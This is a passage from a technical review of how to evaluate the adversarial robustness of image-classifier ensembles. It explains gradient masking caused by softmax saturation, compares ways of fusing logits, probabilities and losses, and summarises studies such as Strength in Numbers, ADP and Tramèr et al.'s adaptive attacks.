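All members have the same denominator, so their relative influence depends only on $p_m(1-p_m)$. This factor is largest, at 0.25, when $p_m = 0.5$. It shrinks roughly as $e^{-|d_m|}$ as $p_m$ approaches 0 or 1, whether the member favors the right class or the wrong one. The examples below use exact arithmetic, and rounding can only make the masking worse.

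### When every member is certain

If all three members have a lead of 20, each gives the true class a probability of $1 - 2.06 \times 10^{-9}$, and the slope of the loss is about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ per member.

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, this brings back the problem of choosing $c$. If moving the image by one unit of distance lowers all three leads by 1, an attack on the averaged probability needs a $c$ of around 500 million to move away from the original image, but the slope grows to 0.25 by the time the leads reach zero.

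The margin on the logarithms of the averaged probabilities avoids this:

$$G = \log \bar p_y - \log \bar p_o, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial d_m} = \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{M\,\bar p_y\,\bar p_o}$$

When all the leads are 20, $\bar p_o$ is as small as $1-p_m$, so the two cancel and the slope is 1/3 per member. If the leads fall together, $G$ falls at a constant rate, and one value of $c$ works all the way to the boundary.

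In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) propose a defence that mixes the probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one, then returns the logarithm of the mixture. They take the logarithm because, they say, most attacks expect logits, so outputting probabilities could mask gradients and make robustness hard to evaluate. The logarithm doesn't change the predicted class, so taking it makes the classifier easier to test without weakening it.

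The logarithm helps PGD less than it helps the Carlini-Wagner attack, because PGD's steps don't depend on the size of the gradient. With two classes, every loss that falls as $\bar p_y$ rises has a gradient in the same direction, so in exact arithmetic PGD takes the same steps with $G$ as with cross-entropy. When all three members have equal leads, those steps are also good, because the members get equal weight.

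### When one member is already fooled

Suppose the attack progresses until the leads are 20, 20 and −10. The third member is wrong, but the average probability of the correct class is still 0.667, so the ensemble is right. To change the ensemble's label, the attack has to lower the lead of one of the first two members.

The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for each of the first two members and $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the third, which is the fooled one. The fooled member therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence as either of the others. Its loss is still steep while theirs are almost flat, and this difference outweighs its very small share $s_m$ of the true-class probability.

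Suppose brightening one pixel would lower the first two members' leads by 1 each and raise the third's by 0.001. The attacker should clearly brighten it. The first two members together lower the sum of the probabilities by about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, but the third raises it by $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The total is positive, so PGD darkens the pixel, which makes the first two members more certain of the right answer. The sign step can't correct this, because PGD takes the sign after adding up the members' contributions.

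The attack can also gain almost nothing more from the third member. However negative that member's lead becomes, the averaged probability can't fall below 2/3 until another member weakens. If the attack keeps lowering that lead, the third member's slope shrinks too, and it stops dominating the gradient once its lead is around −20. The perturbation bound may not allow a lead that low, and the steps toward it can raise the other members' leads.

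Taking the logarithm doesn't help either. Moving from $\bar p_y$ to $G$ multiplies every member's slope by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at 22,000. $G$ is also a poor measure of progress, because it follows the same flat-then-steep curve that made probabilities a bad objective for a single network. As the first member's lead falls from 20 to 5, with the others unchanged, $G$ only falls from 0.693 to 0.683. It then falls to zero over the last five units.

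With more than two classes, different losses on $\bar p$ can point in different directions, but the limitation remains. Any such loss reaches member $m$'s logits through the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial \bar p_i}{\partial z_k^{(m)}} = \frac{1}{M}\,p_i^{(m)}\left(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k^{(m)}\right)$$

Leaving aside the factor $1/M$, none of these derivatives can be larger than the total probability the member gives to classes other than its top one. If that probability is $10^{-9}$, no loss on the ensemble's output can give the member much weight in the gradient compared with a less certain member.

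The table compares the slopes of several objectives an attacker might use. Each slope is a magnitude per unit of lead. The last row uses the ensemble members' own margins, described below.

| Objective | Leads 20, 20, 20: each member | Leads 20, 20, −10: members 1 and 2 | Leads 20, 20, −10: member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of averaged probabilities | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
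| Margin on log-averaged probabilities | 0.33 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mean of member cross-entropies | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy of averaged logits | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Margin on averaged logits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean of member margins, fooled members dropped | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

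The mean of the members' cross-entropies is worst, with the fooled member counting almost 500 million times as much as the others. If fooled members dominate, that could explain why Strauss and colleagues found an attack of this type less effective than attacking a single member, though they didn't measure whether fooled members dominated.

Averaging probabilities causes this problem only when the members that are still right are more certain than the ones that are wrong. In the earlier example with three classes, two members gave cat a probability of 0.867 and the third was thoroughly fooled. The derivative for the cat logit is about 0.067 for each of the first two members and 0.00003 for the third, so the attack focuses on the two members that are still right. How often the problem occurs depends on how the members were trained, and in particular on how large their logits become.

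### A separate margin for each member

An attacker with white-box access can avoid the averaged output altogether and use the logits inside each member. With two classes, the simplest objective to minimise is

$$F = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max(d_m, -\kappa)$$

Each member contributes its lead to the loss until that lead falls to −κ, after which it contributes a constant and has no gradient. With leads of 20, 20 and −10 and κ = 5, the first two members have a slope of 1 and the third has a slope of 0, so the attack keeps lowering the first two leads and ignores the third member, which it has already fooled. For a targeted attack with more classes, each term becomes the targeted margin loss on that member's logits.

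The choice of κ matters more here than for a single network, where κ = 0 is enough to change the label. Suppose κ is zero and the attack brings the leads to 20, −0.1 and −0.1. Two of the three members are wrong, but each still gives the true class a probability of 0.475, so the average is 0.65 and the ensemble is right. If the first member stays certain, the other two need leads below about −1.1 (exactly, $-\log 3$) before the average falls below one half. An attack that drops each member as soon as it is fooled can therefore stop before the ensemble is fooled.

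Some evidence suggests that dropping members doesn't always improve an attack. *Strength in Numbers* found that clipping each network's loss weakened attacks that combined separate logit margins for four adversarially trained networks. The paper doesn't give the clipping threshold, so it's hard to tell whether clipping too early was the cause. Another possible cause is that once a member has no gradient, later steps can undo the progress made on it. An attacker has good reason to attack the summed loss both with and without clipping and keep whichever adversarial examples work.

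An attack doesn't always need to fool every member. With leads of 0.2, 0.2 and −10, two of the three members are right, but the averaged probability of the correct class is 0.367, so the ensemble is wrong. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) bases its attack partly on such cases and adjusts the members' weights as the attack runs. Simpler attacks benefit from checking the deployed ensemble after each step and stopping as soon as its label changes.

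With more than two classes, the members may also fail in different directions. Suppose three members give cat, dog and truck these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Member 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.303 | 0.303 |

The attack has fooled two members, but the ensemble still classifies the image as cat because those members predict different wrong classes. Untargeted margins allow this because the attack can satisfy each member's term with whichever wrong class is easiest for that member. Choosing one target class for all the members, and repeating the attack for each possible target, prevents this but takes more computation.

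### The same logits, a different label

Averaging the logits looks like the easiest way to get a single logit vector, and it gives every member the same weight. But it also changes the classifier. The two rules can disagree in either direction:

| Leads | Averaged probability of true class | Label | Averaged lead | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, −2, −2 | 0.413 | wrong | 2.67 | right |
| −12, 2, 2 | 0.587 | right | −2.67 | wrong |

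In the first row, the one correct member outweighs the other two when the ensemble averages logits, but not when it averages probabilities. In the second row, as with the cat photograph, one member is badly fooled, and it outweighs the two correct members only when the ensemble averages logits.

An evaluator who attacks a probability-averaging ensemble using averaged logits can therefore make two mistakes. The evaluator may count an image as a success when it fools the logit average but not the real ensemble, or count an image as robust when a perturbed version tried during the attack had already fooled the real ensemble. Both mistakes are easy to avoid by taking gradients from the averaged logits but using the deployed rule to check whether each candidate image is adversarial. If the evaluator also replaces the deployed rule in the final count, the resulting robust accuracy is that of a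 different classifier.

The limit on each member's influence hinders attackers, but it is also a real property of the ensemble, and Bai and colleagues use it deliberately. If the robust network has a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half, an attacker who completely controls the accurate network can shift the mixture's probability for any class by at most $1-\alpha$. Bai and colleagues show that the mixture keeps the robust network's label as long as that network's top probability exceeds every other by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is one third when $\alpha = 0.75$. Averaging logits gives no such guarantee, because the accurate network's logits have no upper limit. So when an attack on averaged logits succeeds but the deployed ensemble resists the same image, the difference may reflect real robustness at that image and does not by itself establish masking.

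### What "Carlini-Wagner does not apply" means

This statement is true in a narrow sense for an ensemble that outputs probabilities. The standard attack uses the logits that go into a network's final softmax, and the ensemble has no such layer. An attack program written for logits will stop with an error or, worse, treat the averaged probabilities as logits. It then computes a margin from probabilities, a method that often failed even against ordinary single networks. If the program uses cross-entropy instead, it applies softmax a second time. Two-class probabilities of 1 and 0 then become 0.73 and 0.27, so the loss can't exceed 1.31 even when the ensemble gives the wrong class a probability of 1.

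An ensemble that averages probabilities may still be vulnerable to attacks that use a margin loss. This loss requires values that change steadily with the image, and a white-box attacker has such values for every member. The attacker can take the margin on the logarithm of the average, on the average of the logits or on each member separately. None of these is reliable alone. The logarithm fails when a fooled member dominates, averaged logits describe a different classifier, and separate margins depend on κ and the choice of target. Because they fail for different reasons, an image that resists one may well be vulnerable to another. A paper that reports only that the attack could not run has not tested whether its defence resists that attack.

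An attacker who sees only the averaged probabilities can take their logarithms, but does not have the members' logits and cannot tell from the average which members are certain. This attacker has to estimate gradients from queries or rely on transfer attacks. That may hinder attacks in practice, but it is a much weaker protection than white-box robustness.

### Fusing logits, probabilities or losses

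Attackers faced the same choice of combining rule when they began to use several networks to produce adversarial examples that transfer. According to *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), Liu and colleagues first averaged the networks' probabilities, and Dong and colleagues then proposed averaging the logits or the losses instead. With weights $w_k$ that add up to one, the three objectives are

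$$-\log \sum_k w_k\,p_y^{(k)}, \qquad -\log \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_k w_k\,z^{(k)}\right)_y, \qquad -\sum_k w_k \log p_y^{(k)}$$

for probabilities, logits and losses respectively. With equal weights, these are the three losses whose derivatives appear above.

Dong and colleagues compared them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 16/255. They took four normally trained networks, attacked three together for ten steps, and tested the resulting images on the fourth. The table shows success rates for a plain iterative attack and one with momentum, averaged over the four choices of held-out network.

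| What the attacker fused | Attacked networks, plain | Held-out network, plain | Attacked networks, momentum | Held-out network, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 99.7% | 57.8% | 99.6% | 78.8% |
| Probabilities | 96.9% | 50.8% | 98.0% | 75.4% |
| Losses | 95.5% | 49.8% | 97.3% | 72.6% |

Fusing logits beat fusing probabilities in 22 of 24 comparisons, including those with a one-step attack, so Dong and colleagues are nearly right to conclude that it is consistently better. The exceptions are the two iterative attacks on the three Inception-type networks, with the fourth network, a ResNet, held out. These attacks succeeded 99.9% and 99.8% of the time with fused probabilities, and 99.6% of the time each with fused logits.

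Their explanation is that logits preserve the fine detail of each network's output. The slopes for leads of 20, 20 and −10 suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the methods weight the members differently. Fusing logits weights all members equally, while fusing probabilities gives a fooled member thousands of times more weight than the others, and fusing losses gives it hundreds of millions of times more. The measured success rates come in the same order. However, this only compares a toy example with a set of averages, since nobody recorded how certain the networks were during the attacks.

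The gaps are also small. On the attacked networks, switching from probabilities to logits raised the plain attack's success rate by less than three percentage points. These networks had no defence, and for most images, every version of the attack succeeded. So averaging probabilities doesn't by itself make an ensemble of ordinary networks look robust at this bound. The choice of objective could matter much more for a defence whose members are saturated or trained to have conflicting gradients, but this experiment didn't include one.

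### Defences that average logits

Some defenders have moved to logits as well. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines five networks that detect AI-generated images. It fuses their logits because softmax squeezes large differences between logits into almost identical probabilities, which can hide disagreement among the networks. For example, a network with a lead of 20 and one with a lead of 8 look nearly the same after softmax. The saturation that hinders an attacker therefore also affects the ensemble's prediction.

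Their results only partly support the choice of logit fusion. The full system, with logit fusion, hand-set weights and two correction rules, had an F1 score (a measure of how well the labels match the truth) of 80.89 on distorted images, compared with 79.83 for averaged probabilities. But logit fusion with equal weights scored only 78.83. Its AUC, which measures how well the scores rank fake images above real ones, was higher than that of averaged probabilities, at 90.49 compared with 89.83. The logits seem to have carried more information, but equal weighting seems to have been worse at turning it into labels.

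A known weakness of averaging logits is that one network can outweigh the others with a single extreme logit. One of Wu and colleagues' correction rules addresses this by removing the high-resolution network from the average if it disagrees with at least three of the other four networks. Their robustness tests used blur, compression and similar distortions, so they are not evidence about adversarial attacks.

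Averaging logits doesn't prevent gradient masking either, because the softmax after the average can still saturate. With leads of 20, 20 and 20, cross-entropy has the same tiny slope under both rules. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages the logits of three networks distilled from a common teacher, using a different high temperature for each class. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 and ten steps of 0.01, the basic iterative method fooled the paper's most resistant ensemble on 40.5% of the images it had classified correctly. PGD, with the same bound, step size and number of steps, fooled it on 88.7%. The usual difference between the two attacks is PGD's random start, which shouldn't matter this much if the gradient at the original image is informative.

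The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of the images, but it had no fixed perturbation bound, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Still, the gap between the two bounded attacks suggests that masking accounts for much of the low 40.5% success rate. Combining the networks probably didn't cause the masking, because when Naseem and colleagues attacked the three networks one at a time, the average success rates were almost the same, at 41.8% for the basic iterative method and 87.8% for PGD. Both attacks succeeded 99.5% of the time against the undistilled teacher, so distillation is the more likely cause.

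## Testing an ensemble with its softmax removed (2018)

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They found obfuscated gradients in seven, identified three kinds of problem among those seven, and developed an attack technique for each kind.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because one step of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. The attacker can run the classifier forwards unchanged but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A stochastic gradient varies because the defence makes random choices. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all possible choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged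 the gradient over random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT), and reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a long optimisation loop that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker can get around this by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

A saturated softmax inside an ensemble fits Athalye and colleagues' definition of shattered gradients better than their definition of vanishing gradients, which they apply to very deep computations. Shattered gradients can come from numerical instability, such as when a probability rounds to exactly 1. They can also come from differentiable operations whose gradient doesn't lead to a higher loss overall, as when a fooled member dominates the ensemble's gradient.

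They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger bound doesn't make the attack succeed much more often.

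None of these signs should appear if the white-box attack is working well. For instance, a white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, so it should never do worse. But Athalye and colleagues warn that masking may occur without any of the signs.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained networks on adversarial examples. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. However, masking can still occur with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. A transfer attack reduced this to 67%, and an attack with a smooth approximation reduced it to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The training had used a weak attack, so the network had learned to resist only weak attacks.

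An ensemble that averages probabilities could have the same problem. If the softmax weakens the attack during training, the members are never trained on strong adversarial examples, and they will look robust when tested with the same attack.

### Training the ensemble as one model

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under the worst allowed perturbation:

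$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. In *Strength in Numbers*, Edward Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind applied this procedure to a whole probability-output ensemble. They wanted to know whether extra computation improves robustness more when used for one larger network or for several smaller ones.

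1. Add a little random noise to each image in a batch.
2. Take seven sign steps that raise the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities, staying within the bound.
3. Add the ensemble's loss on the altered images to its loss on the originals.
4. Update every member's weights to lower this total.

The members have the same architecture and are trained on the same images, so they differ only in their random starting weights. The procedure is easy to confuse with *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains a single network, partly on adversarial examples computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed.

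The experiments used Wide ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. Grefenstette and colleagues trained ensembles of two and four members, with and without adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained a single network of the same size as one member and a wider one with about as many parameters as the two-member ensemble. They also combined two networks after training each against its own adversarial examples. Their main attack, which they call PGD, set its steps with the Adam optimiser instead of the sign of the gradient.

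Over the last ten evaluations of training, the pair trained without adversarial examples averaged 44% accuracy after 5 attack steps and 30% after 20. A 500-step test used different snapshots, saved when each model did best against a short attack. The pair's snapshot had 52% accuracy after 5 steps, 38% after 20, and 2% after 500. The table gives the accuracies for these snapshots.

| Model | Unaltered | 5 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps | Transfer attack |
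|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 95% | 29% | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| Pair, ordinary training | 95% | 52% | 38% | 2% | 22% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 46% | 45% | 44% | 81% |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85% | 48% | 47% | 47% | 84% |
| Pair, trained together on adversarial examples | 87% | 56% | 52% | 52% | 85% |

After 20 steps, averaging two ordinary networks seems to have added 29 percentage points of robustness. After 500 steps, the pair does slightly worse than the single network, so none of that gain was real. The transfer attack's result was already a warning sign, because it left the ordinary pair with 22% accuracy, 16 points less than the 20-step white-box attack did. The ordinary four-member ensemble showed the same pattern, with 34% accuracy after 20 steps at the end of training but only 26% under the transfer attack. Grefenstette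 and colleagues give no 500-step figure for this ensemble.

The ordinary pair is a borderline case of gradient masking, because its gradients eventually led to adversarial examples. Either saturation or conflicting gradients could explain the delay, but nobody tested this ensemble with its softmax removed.

The jointly trained pair lost only four points between 5 and 20 steps, and no more by 500. It finished five points ahead of the wider network. The separately trained pair finished level with the wider network at 47%, which suggests that the advantage came from training the members together. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that an ensemble is a better use of parameters than one larger network.

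Later evidence makes that conclusion look less general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, trained five ResNet-18 networks together on adversarial examples and compared them with one ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters. Under a 20-step attack at the same bound, the ensemble kept 51.73% accuracy and the single network kept 52.32%. The ensemble didn't show the expected advantage, though this isn't an exact replication because their framework combines the members' scores instead of their probabilities.

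### Two ways around the softmax

The best ensemble in *Strength in Numbers*, the four-member one with joint adversarial training, kept 52–53% accuracy after 20 attack steps. To check whether saturation was hiding adversarial examples, Grefenstette and colleagues ran two kinds of test that avoid the softmax. In both, they kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100.

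In the first test, they kept the ensemble as it was but attacked the members' logits. The attack lowered the average of the members' margins,

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(z_y^{(m)} - \max_{i \ne y} z_i^{(m)}\right)$$

which gives every member equal weight however certain it is. This left 49.7% robust accuracy. Attacking one randomly chosen member at each step worked almost as well, given enough steps. Attacking whichever member had the largest adversarial loss worked much less well. A likely reason is that such an attack keeps returning to the member it has already fooled most, which is the same imbalance that averaging probabilities can cause.

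The attack on member margins therefore lowered the earlier figure by about three points. Some of this drop may be due to the extra steps, so the softmax accounts for at most a small part of the robustness measured with the standard attack.

For the second test, Grefenstette and colleagues kept all the trained weights but averaged the members' logits instead of their probabilities, then attacked the resulting classifier.

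| Combining rule | Unaltered images | Under attack | Share of correct images that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% | 56.7% |
| Averaged logits | 86.4% | 48.7% | 56.4% |

Robust accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.2 points. The ratio of the two accuracies, shown in the last column, is almost the same for both rules.

This is a useful control because the two ensembles contain the same members. If saturation had been hiding many adversarial examples, the weaknesses behind them would still be in those networks. Averaging logits removes the softmax between the members' logits and the margin, so PGD should have found many of the hidden examples and robust accuracy should have dropped sharply, as it did for the distilled network in the SecML-Torch tutorial. The attack also matches the classifier, because the attacker follows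 the gradient of the same ensemble that assigns the label.

The drawback is that this ensemble is no longer the original one. Averaging logits can make an ensemble easier or harder to fool at a given image, so the change of rule could have added real robustness at some images and removed masking at others, leaving the total about the same.

Grefenstette and colleagues expected the change to hurt, if anything, since they had trained the members to have their probabilities averaged. They argued that if PGD was close to optimal against the logit average, the true robust accuracy of the original ensemble was unlikely to be much below 48.7%. This estimate is reasonable but isn't a bound, because it assumes the original is about as robust as the altered version. One could test part of that assumption by running the images that fooled the logit average through the original ensemble. The published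 results include only total accuracies, so they don't show whether the two ensembles failed on the same images.

Keeping the original classifier and changing only the attack has a different drawback. If the new attack does no better, there may have been no masking to remove, or the attack may have followed the wrong gradient. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) tested a Carlini-Wagner loss on averaged logits against two randomised classifiers trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The new loss improved the attack on a mixture model but not on a Bayesian neural network. According to the paper, going through logits distorts the gradients for the Bayesian network, because its output is by definition a probability.

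The case for the four-member ensemble is stronger because the two tests have different weaknesses but nearly the same results. The attack on member margins did not change the combining rule, and the logit average had a gradient that matched its classifier. Saturation could explain much of the 49.7% only if both tests missed it.

Both still relied on gradients, however, and their margins allowed the attack to succeed with any wrong class. Attacking each possible target class separately might have lowered robust accuracy further.

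### Weak members in a stronger ensemble

The four members did surprisingly badly on their own. Their accuracy under attack was 23.7%, 34.4%, 38.7% and 43.9%, so even the best was almost six points below the ensemble. On unaltered images, one member was only 49.0% accurate and the best was 79.1% accurate, compared with 87.6% for the ensemble. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust and so has more influence on the average for those images.

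Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020) describe a dilemma in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*. Adversarial examples computed on the whole ensemble are not the worst ones for any single member, so training on them leaves the members weak. Training every member on the same examples should also make the members more alike. But if each member trains on its own worst examples, the ensemble never learns to resist attacks on the average. The results for the four-member ensemble fit the prediction that the members will be weak. They fit the prediction that the members will be alike less well, because the ensemble scored more than eight points higher than its best member on unaltered images, which is unlikely if all four make the same mistakes.

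Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tried to use these differences by assigning each adversarial example computed on the whole ensemble to one member, most often the one that gives the true class the highest probability. In a test with eight networks, robust accuracy under PGD was 46.25%, compared with 42.60% when they assigned the examples at random and 41.31% when they favoured the least confident members. When they added the method to four existing ensemble defences, one improved from 35.53% to 40.36% under AutoAttack, but the other three gained less than two percentage points each.

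Deng and Mu also note that it was still unclear in theory why adversarially trained ensembles should be more robust than single networks. They prove that averaging two networks reduces the expected error on pairs of nearby images from different classes if the loss is fairly flat and each network already does reasonably well on such pairs. The theorem covers fixed images, so it doesn't show how well the average would withstand an attacker who can choose the perturbation.

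More recently, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, trained three small networks on adversarial examples computed on their averaged probabilities. Each network had its own loss, which gave extra weight to images where the other two disagreed. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 59.25% under 20-step PGD, 54.58% when the attack used a Carlini-Wagner loss and 51.75% under AutoAttack, so ordinary PGD overstated its robustness by at least 7.5 points. Increasing the weight of the extra term for adversarial images raised accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under the two stronger attacks, so some of the apparent gain came from resisting PGD in particular. Li and colleagues don't report an attack on the members' separate logits, which might lower accuracy further.

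## Ensembles trained for diversity and the attacks that broke them (2019–2020)

The members in *Strength in Numbers* differed only in their random starting weights. Other researchers made members differ on purpose, hoping that no small change to an image would fool most members at once. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains members to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes. Error-correcting output codes give each part of the ensemble a different classification task. EMPIR combines networks with different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked all three in their 2020 study of thirteen published defences, and their attacks removed almost all of the reported robustness. The three defences failed for different reasons, and only ADP chose its label by averaging its members' probabilities.

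### Rewarding disagreement about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, start from the fact that adversarial examples transfer easily between similar networks. Earlier work had mostly defined diversity by how much the members' errors differ. But modern networks make few errors on their training images, and pushing them to make different ones would cost accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore measured diversity only among the probabilities for the wrong classes:

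1. Take each member's probabilities for a training image and delete the entry for the true class.
2. Rescale what remains to a vector of length 1.
3. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute $\det(V^\top V)$.

The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 0 when two members divide their remaining probability in the same way, and 1 when all the vectors are at right angles. Suppose two members each give cat a probability of 0.867 for the cat photograph. If both give dog 0.117 and truck 0.016, the determinant is 0. If one swaps the figures for dog and truck, the determinant rises to 0.93, although both still give cat 0.867.

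The training loss combines this measure with the members' own losses and the entropy $H$ of the averaged probabilities, which is high when the average is spread over many classes:

$$L_{\text{ADP}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p_y^{(m)} \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta \log \det(V^\top V)$$

Pang and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. They proved that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term, because the best solution then has every member give the true class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for the wrong classes. With both terms, and with networks flexible enough to produce any output, the best solution divides the wrong classes among the members. With three members and ten classes, each member spreads its remaining probability evenly over three wrong classes that the others avoid.

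Their formula for this optimum also gives the true class's probability, which is about 0.59 for three members, ten classes and $\alpha = 2$. A member at 0.59 is far from saturation, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Real networks may not reach the optimum, but ADP pushes its members away from the extreme probabilities that can hide gradients in an average.

The determinant is easy to compute, but it measures the members' diversity on the training images, not on the altered images an attacker would choose. Diversity on those altered images is much harder to measure. *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that calculating the diversity of two networks exactly in the adversarial setting is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

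On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks trained with ADP had an error of 6.56% on unaltered images, compared with 6.78% for ordinary training. Under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.01, its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary training. The entropy term alone gave 43.2%, so the explicit reward for diversity added only about 5 of the 25 points. Members trained with the entropy term alone were already much more diverse than ordinary ones. Adversarial examples computed on one member also fooled the others less often with ADP than with ordinary training.

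Reducing the transfer of adversarial examples between members gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can attack all the members at once. It should be more of an obstacle to an attacker who lacks the weights and has to craft examples on a substitute network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that Pang and colleagues had not tried an adaptive attack using a substitute network.

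Pang and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, defining its objective on the vector that enters a classifier's softmax. ADP's average has no such vector, so the result depends on what they used in its place. The result also depends heavily on the constant $c$, which sets the weight on misclassification. Accuracy was 80.6% with $c = 0.001$, 54.9% with $c = 0.01$ and 25.6% with $c = 0.1$. Accuracy was still falling at the largest value, so these figures are weak evidence about robustness.

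### Running the attack to the end

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the ADP loss that should cause gradient masking, and expected ordinary gradient attacks to work. They suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early, partly because ADP appeared to beat adversarial training at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure comes from PGD and the second from the basic iterative method. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble led by 32.8% to 30.4%. Under the basic iterative method, ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8%, which is still surprising for a defence that never trains on adversarial examples.

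They also found it odd that the basic iterative method often did better than PGD, since the two differ only in where they start. At ε = 0.01 it left the ADP ensemble with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for PGD. The step size could explain this, because ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε. The basic iterative method starts at the original value, so a pixel can just reach the edge of the allowed range. PGD starts at a random point, so about half the pixels start more than ε from the edge they should reach. The ordinary ensemble showed the same pattern at this bound, with 18.5% accuracy under the basic iterative method and 23.4% under PGD, so ADP was probably not the cause.

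Tramèr and colleagues used the released code and weights, and strengthened the attack one change at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes above it, except that the last two rows add a different attack on the images where PGD had failed.

| Change to the attack on ADP (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of size ε/10 | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
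| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack, 20 steps | 5% |
| Boundary attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

The larger step alone removed 22 points. Ten such steps can move a pixel by 3ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. Using more than 250 steps made no difference.

The boundary attack, by Brendel and Bethge, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies, far outside the bound, and follows the border between right and wrong labels back towards the original. The starting images here came from PGD at ε = 0.15. Class probabilities change steeply near the border, so an attack that stays there is less affected by a flat region around the original image.

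Better settings and repeated attempts with the same type of attack therefore removed about 41 of the 48 points. The remaining images are a better candidate for gradient masking, since converged PGD missed adversarial examples that the boundary attack found. But the test used only three random starts and did not attack the members' logits separately, so the cause could be saturation, a fooled member that dominates the gradient, or bad luck. Yu and colleagues later attacked ADP with MORA, which they built for ensembles.

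### A codeword for every class

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed an idea from telecommunications, where engineers send messages over noisy lines using codewords that differ in many positions, so that a few errors cannot turn one into another. Verma and Swami gave each class a codeword of $N$ entries, each +1 or −1, and trained the ensemble to output the codeword of the image's class. Each network in the ensemble produced a group of the entries and shared no weights with the others.

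An ordinary label has a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. This is a very weak code because the labels of any two classes differ in only two entries. In the Hadamard codes that Verma and Swami chose, any two codewords differ in exactly half their entries. Codewords with 32 entries differ in 16, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword tolerates up to 7 wrong entries.

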